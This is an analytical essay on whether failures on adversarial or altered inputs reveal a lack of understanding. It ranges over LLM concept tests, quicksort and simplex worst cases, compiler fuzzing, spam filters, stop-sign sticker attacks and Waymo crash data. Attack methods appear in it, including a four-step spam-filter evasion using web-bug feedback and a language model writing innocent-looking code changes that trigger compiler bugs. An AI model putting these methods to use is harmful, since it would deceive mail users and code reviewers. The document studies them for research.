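The researchers used definitions as the keystone in their experiment. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to classify examples of each concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly.

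| Model | Classify | Produce | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

For the classification questions, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing, which gets half of them wrong, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models gave the wrong answer about 27 per cent of the time.

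The researchers didn't choose these questions because a model had failed on them, so the objection about determined searches hardly applies. Someone who understands slant rhyme should not misjudge a quarter of the examples, and the models did only moderately better than guessing. This is substantial evidence about the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

The claim that these rates show a special kind of false understanding is harder to defend. People can also recite a definition they can't apply, in which case a definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single definition is a possible concern. Giving the same three tasks to people who have defined the concept correctly would test this. If they misclassified 5 per cent of the examples, the models' 27 per cent would reveal a real difference. But the examples of psychological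 bias came from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and even experts can disagree about such material.

A deeper problem with the formal definition is that it requires $f$ to equal $f^*$ on every piece of text. A person who once misjudges a slant rhyme when she is tired does not meet that standard. If her mistake counts as part of her interpretation, then almost nobody understands any concept, and no short exam is a keystone. If it is only a slip, then some of the models' errors may be slips too, and the definition cannot separate them from misunderstandings.

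The definition precisely describes one kind of failure. If a model gives a combination of right and wrong answers that no person would give, it probably doesn't have the same concept as people, and we can't draw the conclusions from its exam results that we would draw from a person's. It could still have a workable concept of its own. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is stronger evidence against that than an ordinary mistake would be, because its answers contradicted each other. But the contradiction doesn't necessarily show that it lacked the concept of rhyme, since a poet who knows what a rhyme is can also write a bad line and then see that it doesn't rhyme.

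### Limits that have little to do with the task

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers are too quick to infer a lack of competence from a model's failures. It uses the distinction between competence and performance, and identifies three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail.

A test may demand a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model distinguishes the correct "Every child has studied" from the incorrect "Every child have studied", a researcher can ask it which sentence is better or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Asking also tests the model's ability to answer questions about grammar, which is different from knowing grammar. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, so some models that fail the question still track the grammar.

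Comparisons between language models and people often go wrong because the people are better prepared for the test. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any that people had tried.

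The model may also do too little computation before it answers. Language models do much better on many problems if they can write out intermediate steps first. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that repeats its internal processing a variable number of times. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model rated "jars" as more likely after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" as more likely after more, with no additional training in between.

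One process inside a network may interfere with another. For example, small networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic can learn a general method while memorised answers still spoil their results. Further training then removes the memorised answers.

This argument is convincing as a warning, but these excuses must pass the same test as the bookkeeper's lapse of memory, which is that removing the limit restores the right answers. Poor arithmetic passes this test for Phi-2, since changing the numbers no longer had an effect once a computer did the sums. Phi-2's mistakes in adding up the results therefore don't show that it couldn't follow those problems.

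The kiwi problem is different because deciding which facts matter is part of understanding a word problem, not an extra skill. More room to calculate seems to help. GPT-4o scored 63.1 per cent, while o1-preview, which writes long reasoning before it answers, scored 77.4 but still got more than a fifth of the answers wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause. This helped some weak models a good deal but did not help several stronger ones. Ivanova and colleagues suggest the simpler check of telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. If that were enough to correct the errors, the models would already have been able to ignore the small kiwis and would have misjudged only what the questioner wanted.

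Longer reasoning did not clearly help with the 32 concepts either. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning, unlike DeepSeek-V3, but it did clearly worse than V3 at editing and no better at producing examples. Its lower error rate in classification could be due to chance.

The model might have answered 185 because a habit of using every number overrode a sound reading of the problem. The experiments on clock arithmetic show only that such interference is possible. If the habit usually overrides the sound reading, the model can't reliably solve problems of this kind, whatever else it has learned.

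*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out a double standard that Buckner named "anthropofabulation". Researchers excuse people's mistakes as slips, then expect a model to be nearly perfect before they credit it with the same competence. Jia and Liang avoided this by measuring people's mistakes and working out how many had nothing to do with the added sentences. Research on altered arithmetic problems would be easier to interpret if it had done the same.

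Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a model that adds by a general method can add, even if people use a different method, but a model that looks up stored sums cannot. They would therefore reject the argument that a language model lacks understanding just because it works unlike a person. They would still fault the word-matching programs, whose method failed when someone swapped the judge and the lawyer.

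### Better models or familiar tests?

A test is much less useful for measuring understanding once its questions are in the training data, because a model can then score well from memory. GSM8K may already have had this problem in 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that leaked questions are one reason 21 of 25 models did better on the original problems than on the new versions.

The early improvement on the altered reading passages seems to have come from a general gain in accuracy. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* reported in 2019 that its best model, which had trained on calculated perturbations rather than distracting sentences, also scored highest on Jia and Liang's altered passages. The paper attributed these scores largely to the model's higher accuracy on ordinary passages and found little added resistance to the distractions.

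Training a model on one kind of altered problem does not always help it solve another. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems, each with one extra clause that affected the answer. The model became slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two such clauses. A pupil who had learned how to handle an extra condition would not get worse at problems with two.

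In 2024, GPT-4o was already equally accurate on the original problems and the versions with changed names and numbers, so newer models had almost no gap left to close. Apple has since published those problems, and a newer model's high score might partly reflect training on them. The irrelevant clauses are a better test of progress because Apple kept the full set private. But *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* does not show that newer models have overcome a weakness. It used the 2024 version of GPT-4o, which also did well on the filtered clauses, while the unfiltered ones still caused a large drop in 2026. Its result differs from the original one because of the choice of clauses, not two years of progress.

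Most of this evidence comes from problems in English. *Kosei Uemura*, a researcher's web page at the Canadian institute Mila, describes MGSM-Pro, a test that makes similar changes to problems in nine languages. When the numbers change, the models' scores drop sharply in many of the languages with little training text. Weak knowledge of a language can't be the whole reason, since the models did better on the original problems in the same language. The new numbers may be harder to calculate with, or the models may have seen the original problems before. If neither is the cause, the models' skill with changed numbers in English depends on having seen a great deal of English arithmetic, whereas a person who understands a sum in one language doesn't have to relearn it in another.

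## Sorting routines and compilers with known bad inputs

Ordinary software is much easier to search for errors than a person is, because anyone can search it for as long as they like. Engineers have relied on some of it for decades.

### Why some lists are slow to sort

*Quicksort* is a standard method for sorting a list. It picks one item as the *pivot*, compares every other item with it, and moves the smaller items to one side and the larger ones to the other. It then repeats this on each side until every piece has at most one item. The pieces shrink quickly if the pivots fall near the middle of the sorted order. But if each pivot is the smallest or largest item left, one side is empty and the other is only one item shorter than before.

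For $n$ items in random order, the average number of comparisons is

$$2(n+1)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)-4n$$

which is about 2 million for 100,000 items. The worst case takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or about 5 billion. Programmers say that the sort has "gone quadratic", because doubling the length of the list then quadruples the work.

Only a tiny share of orderings are the worst for quicksort. Even with 20 items, the chance that every pivot in a random list is the smallest or largest left is $2^{19}/20!$, about 2 in 10 trillion. But real lists are often partly sorted, and a fully sorted list is one of the worst cases for a quicksort that always takes the first item as its pivot. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) points out that the usual assurance that quicksort is fast depends on randomness in the list or in the choice of pivots, and that most versions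 choose pivots by a fixed rule.

### A list invented during the sort

McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, described a program that builds a slow list for almost any quicksort while the quicksort is running. It takes advantage of how qsort, the sorting function in C's standard library, compares items. Qsort never reads the items itself. It calls a function that the user supplies, which reports which of two items is smaller. McIlroy supplied a function that makes up the answers:

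1. At the start, no item has a value. McIlroy calls such items "gas".
2. When qsort compares two gas items, the adversary gives one of them a fixed value, higher than any value it has fixed so far. That item is now "solid".
3. A solid item always counts as smaller than a gas item. Two solid items compare by their fixed values.
4. In step 2, the adversary tries to fix the pivot first. Its guess is the item that most recently came out of a comparison still as gas.

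Once the pivot's value is fixed, it is smaller than nearly every other item, so nearly all of them land on one side of the partition. The same thing happens in the next round. The answers to the comparisons never contradict each other, and McIlroy ends up with an ordinary list of numbers that fits all of them.

The adversary forced the qsort in Digital Unix to make $n^2/4$ comparisons, which would be 2.5 billion for 100,000 items. McIlroy also used it to find slow lists for a more careful qsort that he had written with Bentley. *Engineering a Sort Function* (Bentley and McIlroy, 1993) had presented that qsort as faster and more robust than existing ones.

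McIlroy's method is about as close as ordinary software comes to a universal error-finder. It works on any quicksort that meets a few assumptions, chiefly that choosing a pivot takes a small, fixed number of comparisons. But it works only on quicksort. When McIlroy tried it on insertion sort, a simpler method that is usually slow on long lists, the sort finished in $n-1$ comparisons, the fewest possible.

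One defence is to choose pivots at random. This does not help while the adversary is running, because the adversary fixes the values after each pivot is chosen. But if someone saves the finished list and sorts it again, new random pivots will almost certainly split it well, while a quicksort with a fixed pivot rule would be slow on it every time.

Another defence, *introsort*, begins as quicksort and switches to a different method, heapsort, if the splits are going badly. Heapsort is usually slower but never goes quadratic. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, which keeps McIlroy's adversary among the operating system's tests, lists the number of comparisons for 4,096 items:

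| Method | Comparisons against the adversary |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

Quicksort needs about 56,500 comparisons for a random list of this length, by the formula above. The adversary therefore makes quicksort with random pivots about 150 times slower than usual, but introsort does less than three times its usual work.

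Quicksort stayed in use because it is usually faster than the safer methods, and because a bad list only slows it down and is still sorted correctly. In this respect, quicksort is a poor analogy for the network that misclassified a panda as a gibbon.

### Seventy variables and 37 million years

The *simplex method* has a similar history. It solves *linear programs*, which are problems of making a weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. An example is finding the most profitable mix of products that a factory's machines and materials allow. The permitted mixes form a many-sided solid, and one of its corners is always a best mix if there is one. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the total, and a *pivot rule* determines which corner comes next.

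In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found linear programs that make this walk extremely long. Greenberg (1997), in *Klee-Minty Polytope Shows Exponential Time Complexity of Simplex Method*, gives a version that has the following form for three variables, none of which may be negative:

$$\text{maximise } 4x_1+2x_2+x_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1\le 5,\quad 4x_1+x_2\le 25,\quad 8x_1+4x_2+x_3\le 125$$

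The best answer is $x_3 = 125$ with the other two at zero. A walk that starts with all three at zero could get there in one step by raising $x_3$. But a common pivot rule raises the variable with the largest weight, here $x_1$, and the walk visits all eight corners. With $n$ variables, it visits all $2^n$ corners, so for 70 variables a computer that took a million steps a second would need about 37 million years.

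Yet companies routinely solve problems with many thousands of variables this way. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that the number of steps in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed an explanation. They let an adversary choose any linear program, add a little random noise to its numbers, and then measure the average number of steps $T$:

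$$\max_{\bar A,\,\bar y}\;\mathbb{E}_{G,\,h}\big[\,T(\bar A+G,\;\bar y+h)\,\big]$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar y$ are the adversary's numbers for the limits, and $G$ and $h$ are noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ relative to the size of those numbers. This quantity is the ordinary worst case when there is no noise, and the average over random problems when the noise is much larger than the adversary's numbers. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, it is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\sigma$, so it grows far more slowly than $2^n$.

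Their version of the method follows the outline of the solid's shadow on a plane. It can take a huge number of steps only if the outline has a huge number of corners, and then most of the edges must be extremely short and almost in line with their neighbours. An adversary can arrange the edges this precisely, but random noise is very likely to disrupt the arrangement.

The original bound on the number of steps was enormous. For $d$ variables and $n$ limits, it grew as $n^{86}d^{55}\sigma^{-30}$. Bach and Huiberts reduced this to

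$$O\!\left(\sigma^{-1/2}\,d^{11/4}\,(\log n)^{7/4}\right)$$

Reducing the noise by a factor of 100 multiplies the old bound by $10^{60}$ and the new one by 10. They also proved that no bound for any version of the simplex method can grow much more slowly than the new one as the noise shrinks.

The theorem may not explain why the simplex method works on real problems. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that in most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the numbers in the constraints are nonzero. Spielman and Teng's noise changes the zeros too. If the noise changes only the nonzero numbers, at least one pivot rule can still take exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's problems.

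Small changes to a real problem can also invalidate its solution. In one well-known example, changing the numbers in a limit by 0.1 per cent made the original solution break that limit by an average of 150 per cent. Bach and colleagues therefore model the software as well as the problem. Real simplex programs accept tiny violations of the limits and sometimes shift the limits slightly, and the researchers prove that the expected number of steps is polynomial under assumptions based on such features.

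Smoothed analysis suggests also checking whether a failure survives a small random change to the input. The failure on Klee and Minty's problems usually disappears if the noise affects every number. The ring attack on KataGo survives much larger changes, since it works from game to game and against several programs.

### Compilers that give wrong answers

A *compiler* translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. A *miscompilation* occurs when the compiler, without warning, produces instructions that don't do what the code specifies. Unlike a slow sort, a miscompilation is an incorrect result.

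In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues searched for such errors with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. At each step, Csmith uses 80 hand-tuned probabilities to choose among the constructs that C's grammar allows. It then checks that the new piece is safe, and discards it if it isn't. The check is necessary because C has 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", such as letting a signed integer overflow. The C standard allows any result from a program that does one of these things, so its output couldn't show that a compiler was wrong.

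Each program prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. GCC's developers judged 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release. All eleven compilers in the study crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. For example, one version of GCC miscompiled a function that tested whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

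Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. Most of these bugs therefore seem specific to one team's code, unlike the mistakes that separately trained networks share.

CompCert's developers had written a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six miscompilations in a part that the proof didn't cover, and two more bugs that arose because the formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. Csmith found no bugs in the proven middle stages, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011 the Csmith researchers had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and the version then in development was the only compiler in which they could find no miscompilation.

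### How many random programs does it take?

Developers fixed most of the bugs that Csmith found, and the tool gradually stopped finding new ones. In 2019 one of its creators ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without a crash or a miscompilation. But this showed only that LLVM could handle the kind of program that Csmith generates.

Later tools search for bugs elsewhere, often with the help of language models. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) had a model rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects. They kept more than half a million valid functions and used an ordinary program to join them into long programs, which exposed 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) reports another 131 bugs from a tool in which a language model designs ways to alter test programs. *GapForge* (2026) uses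 a language model to write tests for parts of GCC and LLVM that earlier tests had not reached.

A weak compiler fails much sooner. A C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs, and Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, does not consider it to be in the same class as GCC or LLVM. In the 2011 study, every version of GCC miscompiled fewer than 0.05 per cent of a million programs. At that rate, the chance of even one error in 101 programs is below 5 per cent. The comparison is rough because Csmith may have had different settings in the two tests.

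Claude's compiler is therefore at least 20 times as likely as one of those versions of GCC to make a single error in the first 101 programs. After a million programs, both would almost certainly have failed at least once, like the invented systems tested on 460 variations of a question.

### Do the errors matter to anyone?

Random programs look very unlike the code that people write. According to Shape of Code's *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (2020), they exercise parts of a compiler that human code rarely reaches. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) note that talks on this kind of testing often prompt questions about whether the bugs are important. In *Compiler Fuzzing*, they checked whether known bugs changed the instructions for real applications, and whether any change made an application misbehave. Misbehaviour was rare, according to Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson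 (2026) in *Proving the Wrong Program*. However, application developers had independently run into at least eight of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported.

Tan and colleagues studied a setting in which someone might trigger such a bug deliberately. They looked at systems that produce a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, so that others don't have to rerun it. The proof covers the compiled program, so it is valid even if the compiler has changed what the program does.

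They first compiled 13 existing programs with and without known compiler bugs. The compiled results were identical in 447 of 552 comparisons, and the rest showed no difference in behaviour. Then they asked a language model to write changes that would look like ordinary improvements and keep the meaning of the source code, but trigger a known bug. It succeeded for 12 of 366 project-bug pairs, in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about \$40 per project. One change made a photo editor return the original picture when the user darkened it by 128 levels. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the new code, because the error was in the compiler.

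The same bugs are almost harmless in ordinary use and dangerous when an attacker can contribute code.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The counter-argument depends on how often a search finds failures in competent systems. If competence means reliability, the evidence from compilers is fairly clear. A search found errors in all eleven compilers tested, including some that people routinely use for safety-critical devices. But the counter-argument's first step, that enough effort will expose a failure in *any* deployed system, is too strong. Heapsort has no quadratic cases, and a long search found no errors in the proven parts of CompCert.

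Compilers, unlike image classifiers, have a written standard for right answers, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues say that nobody wrote down precise rules for many of the transformations compilers perform. Shape of Code suggested in 2025 that the huge stock of open-source programs has become a new specification, since a compiler that can build most of them is probably correct. Still, anyone can work out from the rules of C whether 1 is greater than 255, while nobody has rules for identifying a panda from pixel values.

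Programmers can also find the cause of a compiler bug and remove it. One version of LLVM wrongly shortened the test "$x$ is 0 or less than −3" to "$x$ is less than −3" because it compared 0 with −3 using a method for numbers without a sign, which treats −3 as a very large number. Correcting that comparison fixes every program the error affected. A few bugs often cause many failures. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) describes 1,235 random programs that failed because of 29 bugs in one version of GCC.

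New bugs still turn up after such repairs. Tan and colleagues counted at least 124 miscompilations that LLVM's developers had fixed in about two years and that could plausibly affect programs written in Rust. But the bugs have little in common. Those that Yang and colleagues found in LLVM came from 82 different files, which suggests slips in carrying out many separate rules. By contrast, when researchers trained KataGo to resist one kind of ring, new adversaries often beat it with another, and such similar failures suggest that it lacks one general rule.

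The comparison with compilers is least useful for the question of understanding, because nobody thinks a compiler understands C. The programmers who wrote it do, and when one of them confuses two kinds of comparison in the code, she makes a slip like the bookkeeper's and can usually see the mistake once someone shows her the failing program. No programmer wrote the rule that a trained network follows, so the network's errors can't be excused as slips by someone who understands the rule.

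A compiler can be extremely reliable and useful without understanding anything, so a sceptic can cite compilers against those who defend image classifiers. Researchers still have only people to test if they want to estimate how often a search for bad inputs would find failures in a system that clearly has the concept of a panda.

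## Spam filters and road-sign recognition in use

Much of a spam filter's input comes from people trying to fool it. Some of their messages are true adversarial examples, because the sender worded them to get past the filter and any reader can see they are spam.

### Words that carry spam past a filter

In the early 2000s many filters were *Bayesian*. Such a filter learns from mail that its user has already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. It estimates how common each word is in the two piles, then combines the words $w_1,\dots,w_k$ of a new message:

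$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid w_1,\dots,w_k)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid w_1,\dots,w_k)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

The filter multiplies the likelihood ratios of the words in a message as if the words were independent. Suppose the odds that a message is spam are 1,000 to 1. If the spammer adds four words that are each ten times as common in the recipient's legitimate mail as in spam, the odds fall to 1 to 10, and the message gets through.

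The hard part is finding the words. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped to make these filters popular, argued in 2002 that the best ones are the names of a person's friends and the terms she uses at work, which spammers have no way of knowing. But a program can discover them by trial and error, as John Graham-Cumming explains in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). He had written a filter called POPFile, and in 2004 he told a conference at MIT how he had beaten it:

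1. He sent the same short spam 10,000 times to one user, with random words added to each copy. The user was himself, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004).
2. Each copy contained a *web bug*, a remote image that tells the sender when a message has got through.
3. Whenever a copy got through, he trained a second Bayesian program on the words he had added to it.
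4. The second program ended up with a small set of words that could carry a spam past the filter.

The words seem to have included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". According to a guess in a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Without feedback from the web bug, random words got only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages through.

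Premise 2, that anyone who understood the task would get this input right, is hard to deny for spam filters. Someone who sees "Marriott" at the bottom of an advertisement for pills can still tell that it is an advertisement. The filter only weighs words, and nobody thinks it understands mail.

Early Bayesian spam filters worked very well. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his filter caught over 99.7 per cent of spam, although spammers had begun to design messages to beat such filters. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, found that most Bayesian filters levelled off at 99.9 per cent accuracy. Graham-Cumming tested a filter on 10,075 of his own messages. It caught 99.80 per cent of the spam and wrongly blocked 0.06 per cent of the legitimate mail, or about seven spam messages missed and four legitimate ones blocked. These figures are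 two decades old and come from people who built or promoted such filters, so they are no guide to the error rates of current ones.

### Opponents who never stop

Later attacks also had mixed results. In 2005, according to Graham-Cumming, Lowd and Meek got spam past a simple Bayesian filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail, but retraining the filter stopped all their attacks. Graham-Cumming also tried flooding a filter with spams that each contained one meaningless word, to dilute what it had learned. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered.

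By 2008, Zdziarski was complaining in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that machine learning had degenerated into a cat-and-mouse game between spammers and filter writers. He and others had hoped that filters able to learn would counter spammers by themselves.

Filters have since become parts of larger systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that each mix learned models with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and the system's verdict takes time to appear. Graham-Cumming's method would probably fail against such a system, because 10,000 near-identical messages would attract attention and the sender would get little prompt feedback to learn from.

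A spam filter can stay useful for years even though people keep finding ways past it. Its measured accuracy on the mail users receive includes its performance against spammers' current attacks. This is a stricter test than accuracy on messages that nobody designed to fool it, but a much looser one than requiring it to classify every possible message correctly. The result also depends on who is attacking, since a filter that catches 99.8 per cent of bulk spam may do far worse against an attacker who spends a month targeting one person.

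Blocking remote images took away the spammer's feedback, and retraining updated the word counts. None of the repairs helped the filter understand what an advertisement is, and it was reliable, as a compiler is, without understanding anything.

### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) made road signs the standard example of an attack in the physical world. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, choosing them with a search that allowed for changes in distance, angle and light. A sign-recognition network gave the sign the wrong label they intended in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

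That network only had to name a sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in a street scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including Eykholt's, on four recent cars from best-selling brands. All four had driver-assistance systems that recognise signs and display them to the driver. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available networks and hoped the effect would transfer to the cars.

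Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairs of car and sign. The team tested each attack on every pair with each of two stand-in networks, which made ten tests per attack, and ran each test three times.

| Attack | Success on other systems, as first reported | Tests in which it hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
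| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful attacks worked every time, both on the stop-sign function of one car. No attack succeeded in the other 28 tests. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one test out of eight, so one failed test is weak evidence, but such an attack would almost never fail all 28. However, the team tested in mild conditions, driving at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A faster car would have less time to detect each sign, which might help the attacker.

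### Cars that remember signs

Three of the four cars stored each sign they recognised until they had driven past it, a feature that earlier research had overlooked. When the researchers showed such a car a sign for one second, hid the sign for a minute and then drove on, the car still responded as if the sign were there.

This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose that a car has $k$ separate chances to recognise a sign and that an attack fools it each time with probability $p$, independently. Then

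$$P(\text{real sign hidden})=p^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{false sign accepted})=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a car's system keeps every sign it detects in memory, an attack that hides a sign must work in every video frame, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work in only one. Over ten independent frames, a hiding attack that works 85 per cent of the time in each frame succeeds overall only 20 per cent of the time, while a false-sign attack that works 10 per cent of the time succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real difference is smaller. Even so, when Wang and colleagues recalculated some published results to allow for this memory, success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less.

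The researchers call the memory one potential major factor in the cars' resistance, and their results support this caution. The one car that immediately forgot signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the one car that the stickers fooled had the memory. Something else must explain the difference between those two cars, perhaps how closely each network resembled the stand-ins.

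Remembering signs from one frame to the next is good engineering because road signs don't usually vanish. But the network that looks at each frame may be as easy to fool as before. KataGo's exact rules of capture helped its network in a similar way, and in both cases the whole system is more reliable than its learned part.

### How often driverless cars crash

The drivers of those four cars could still see the stop sign. Waymo's taxis have no driver, and several groups have compared their crash rate with that of human drivers.

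In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. The cars had driven about 50 million miles in four cities without a human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that they had 1.28 crashes of the kind people report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

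The comparison group was everyone else who drove in those cities over the same period, including drunk and drowsy drivers, so beating it is a lower standard than beating a sober, attentive driver. Crash reporting also differs. The IIHS estimates that drivers don't report about half of all crashes to the police, while companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government. The researchers therefore had to judge which driverless crashes a human driver would probably have reported, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. They would have had to miss about 140 more for the two rates to be equal, so errors of judgement are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

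Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the IIHS warns that the sample was small. The cars also drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles also found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that included a comparison with recent cars that had modern safety aids, which helps account for Waymo's cars being newer than most. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

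Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, show 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3, compared with the 58 the company estimated for human drivers. The reduction is large, but two or three more crashes could noticeably change the percentage.

### A school bus with its stop arm out

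American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. The company explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it had updated the software again on all 3,067 cars by mid-November.

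The violations continued. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May. The regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026.

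These failures happened when the cars met the buses on ordinary school mornings, and cameras on the buses recorded them. Because nobody had to search for them, they are, like errors on random inputs, stronger evidence against the cars' driving ability than stickers that failed in 28 of 30 tests.

How much weight the school-bus violations deserve depends on how often they happen, which is uncertain. Waymo told a television station that its cars safely encounter school buses thousands of times every week, so violations may occur in only a small fraction of encounters. But the counts from Austin and Atlanta leave out other cities. People also illegally pass stopped school buses. On 12 January, a Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus in Austin, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary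 account by federal accident investigators.

According to Waymo's recall notice, the cars recognized the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but then wrongly weighed waiting for the bus against not obstructing it. Anyone who knows what a stop arm is for knows that traffic must wait when the arm is out, so a waiting car is not in the bus's way. Freiesleben's complaint that image classifiers do not learn which of two conflicting cues should take priority applies here too. The engineers may be partly at fault, because they wrote the aim of not obstructing buses into the system.

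The incident on 12 January had a different cause. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The request was sensible, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car acted on that answer while the stop arm was still out. The later violations may have several unrelated causes, so they do not yet prove that the update failed in the way KataGo's training on rings did.

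Waymo has since recalled cars for other faults in ordinary traffic. According to one NHTSA recall notice, the software could slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. As an interim remedy, the company restricted the weather its cars operate in. Such restrictions make the cars safer without giving them any new ability.

### Why attacks on these systems stay rare

Security researchers had published hundreds of attacks on learned models by 2022, yet Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident caused by an adversarial example in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm done by AI systems. They conclude that real attackers prefer simpler methods.

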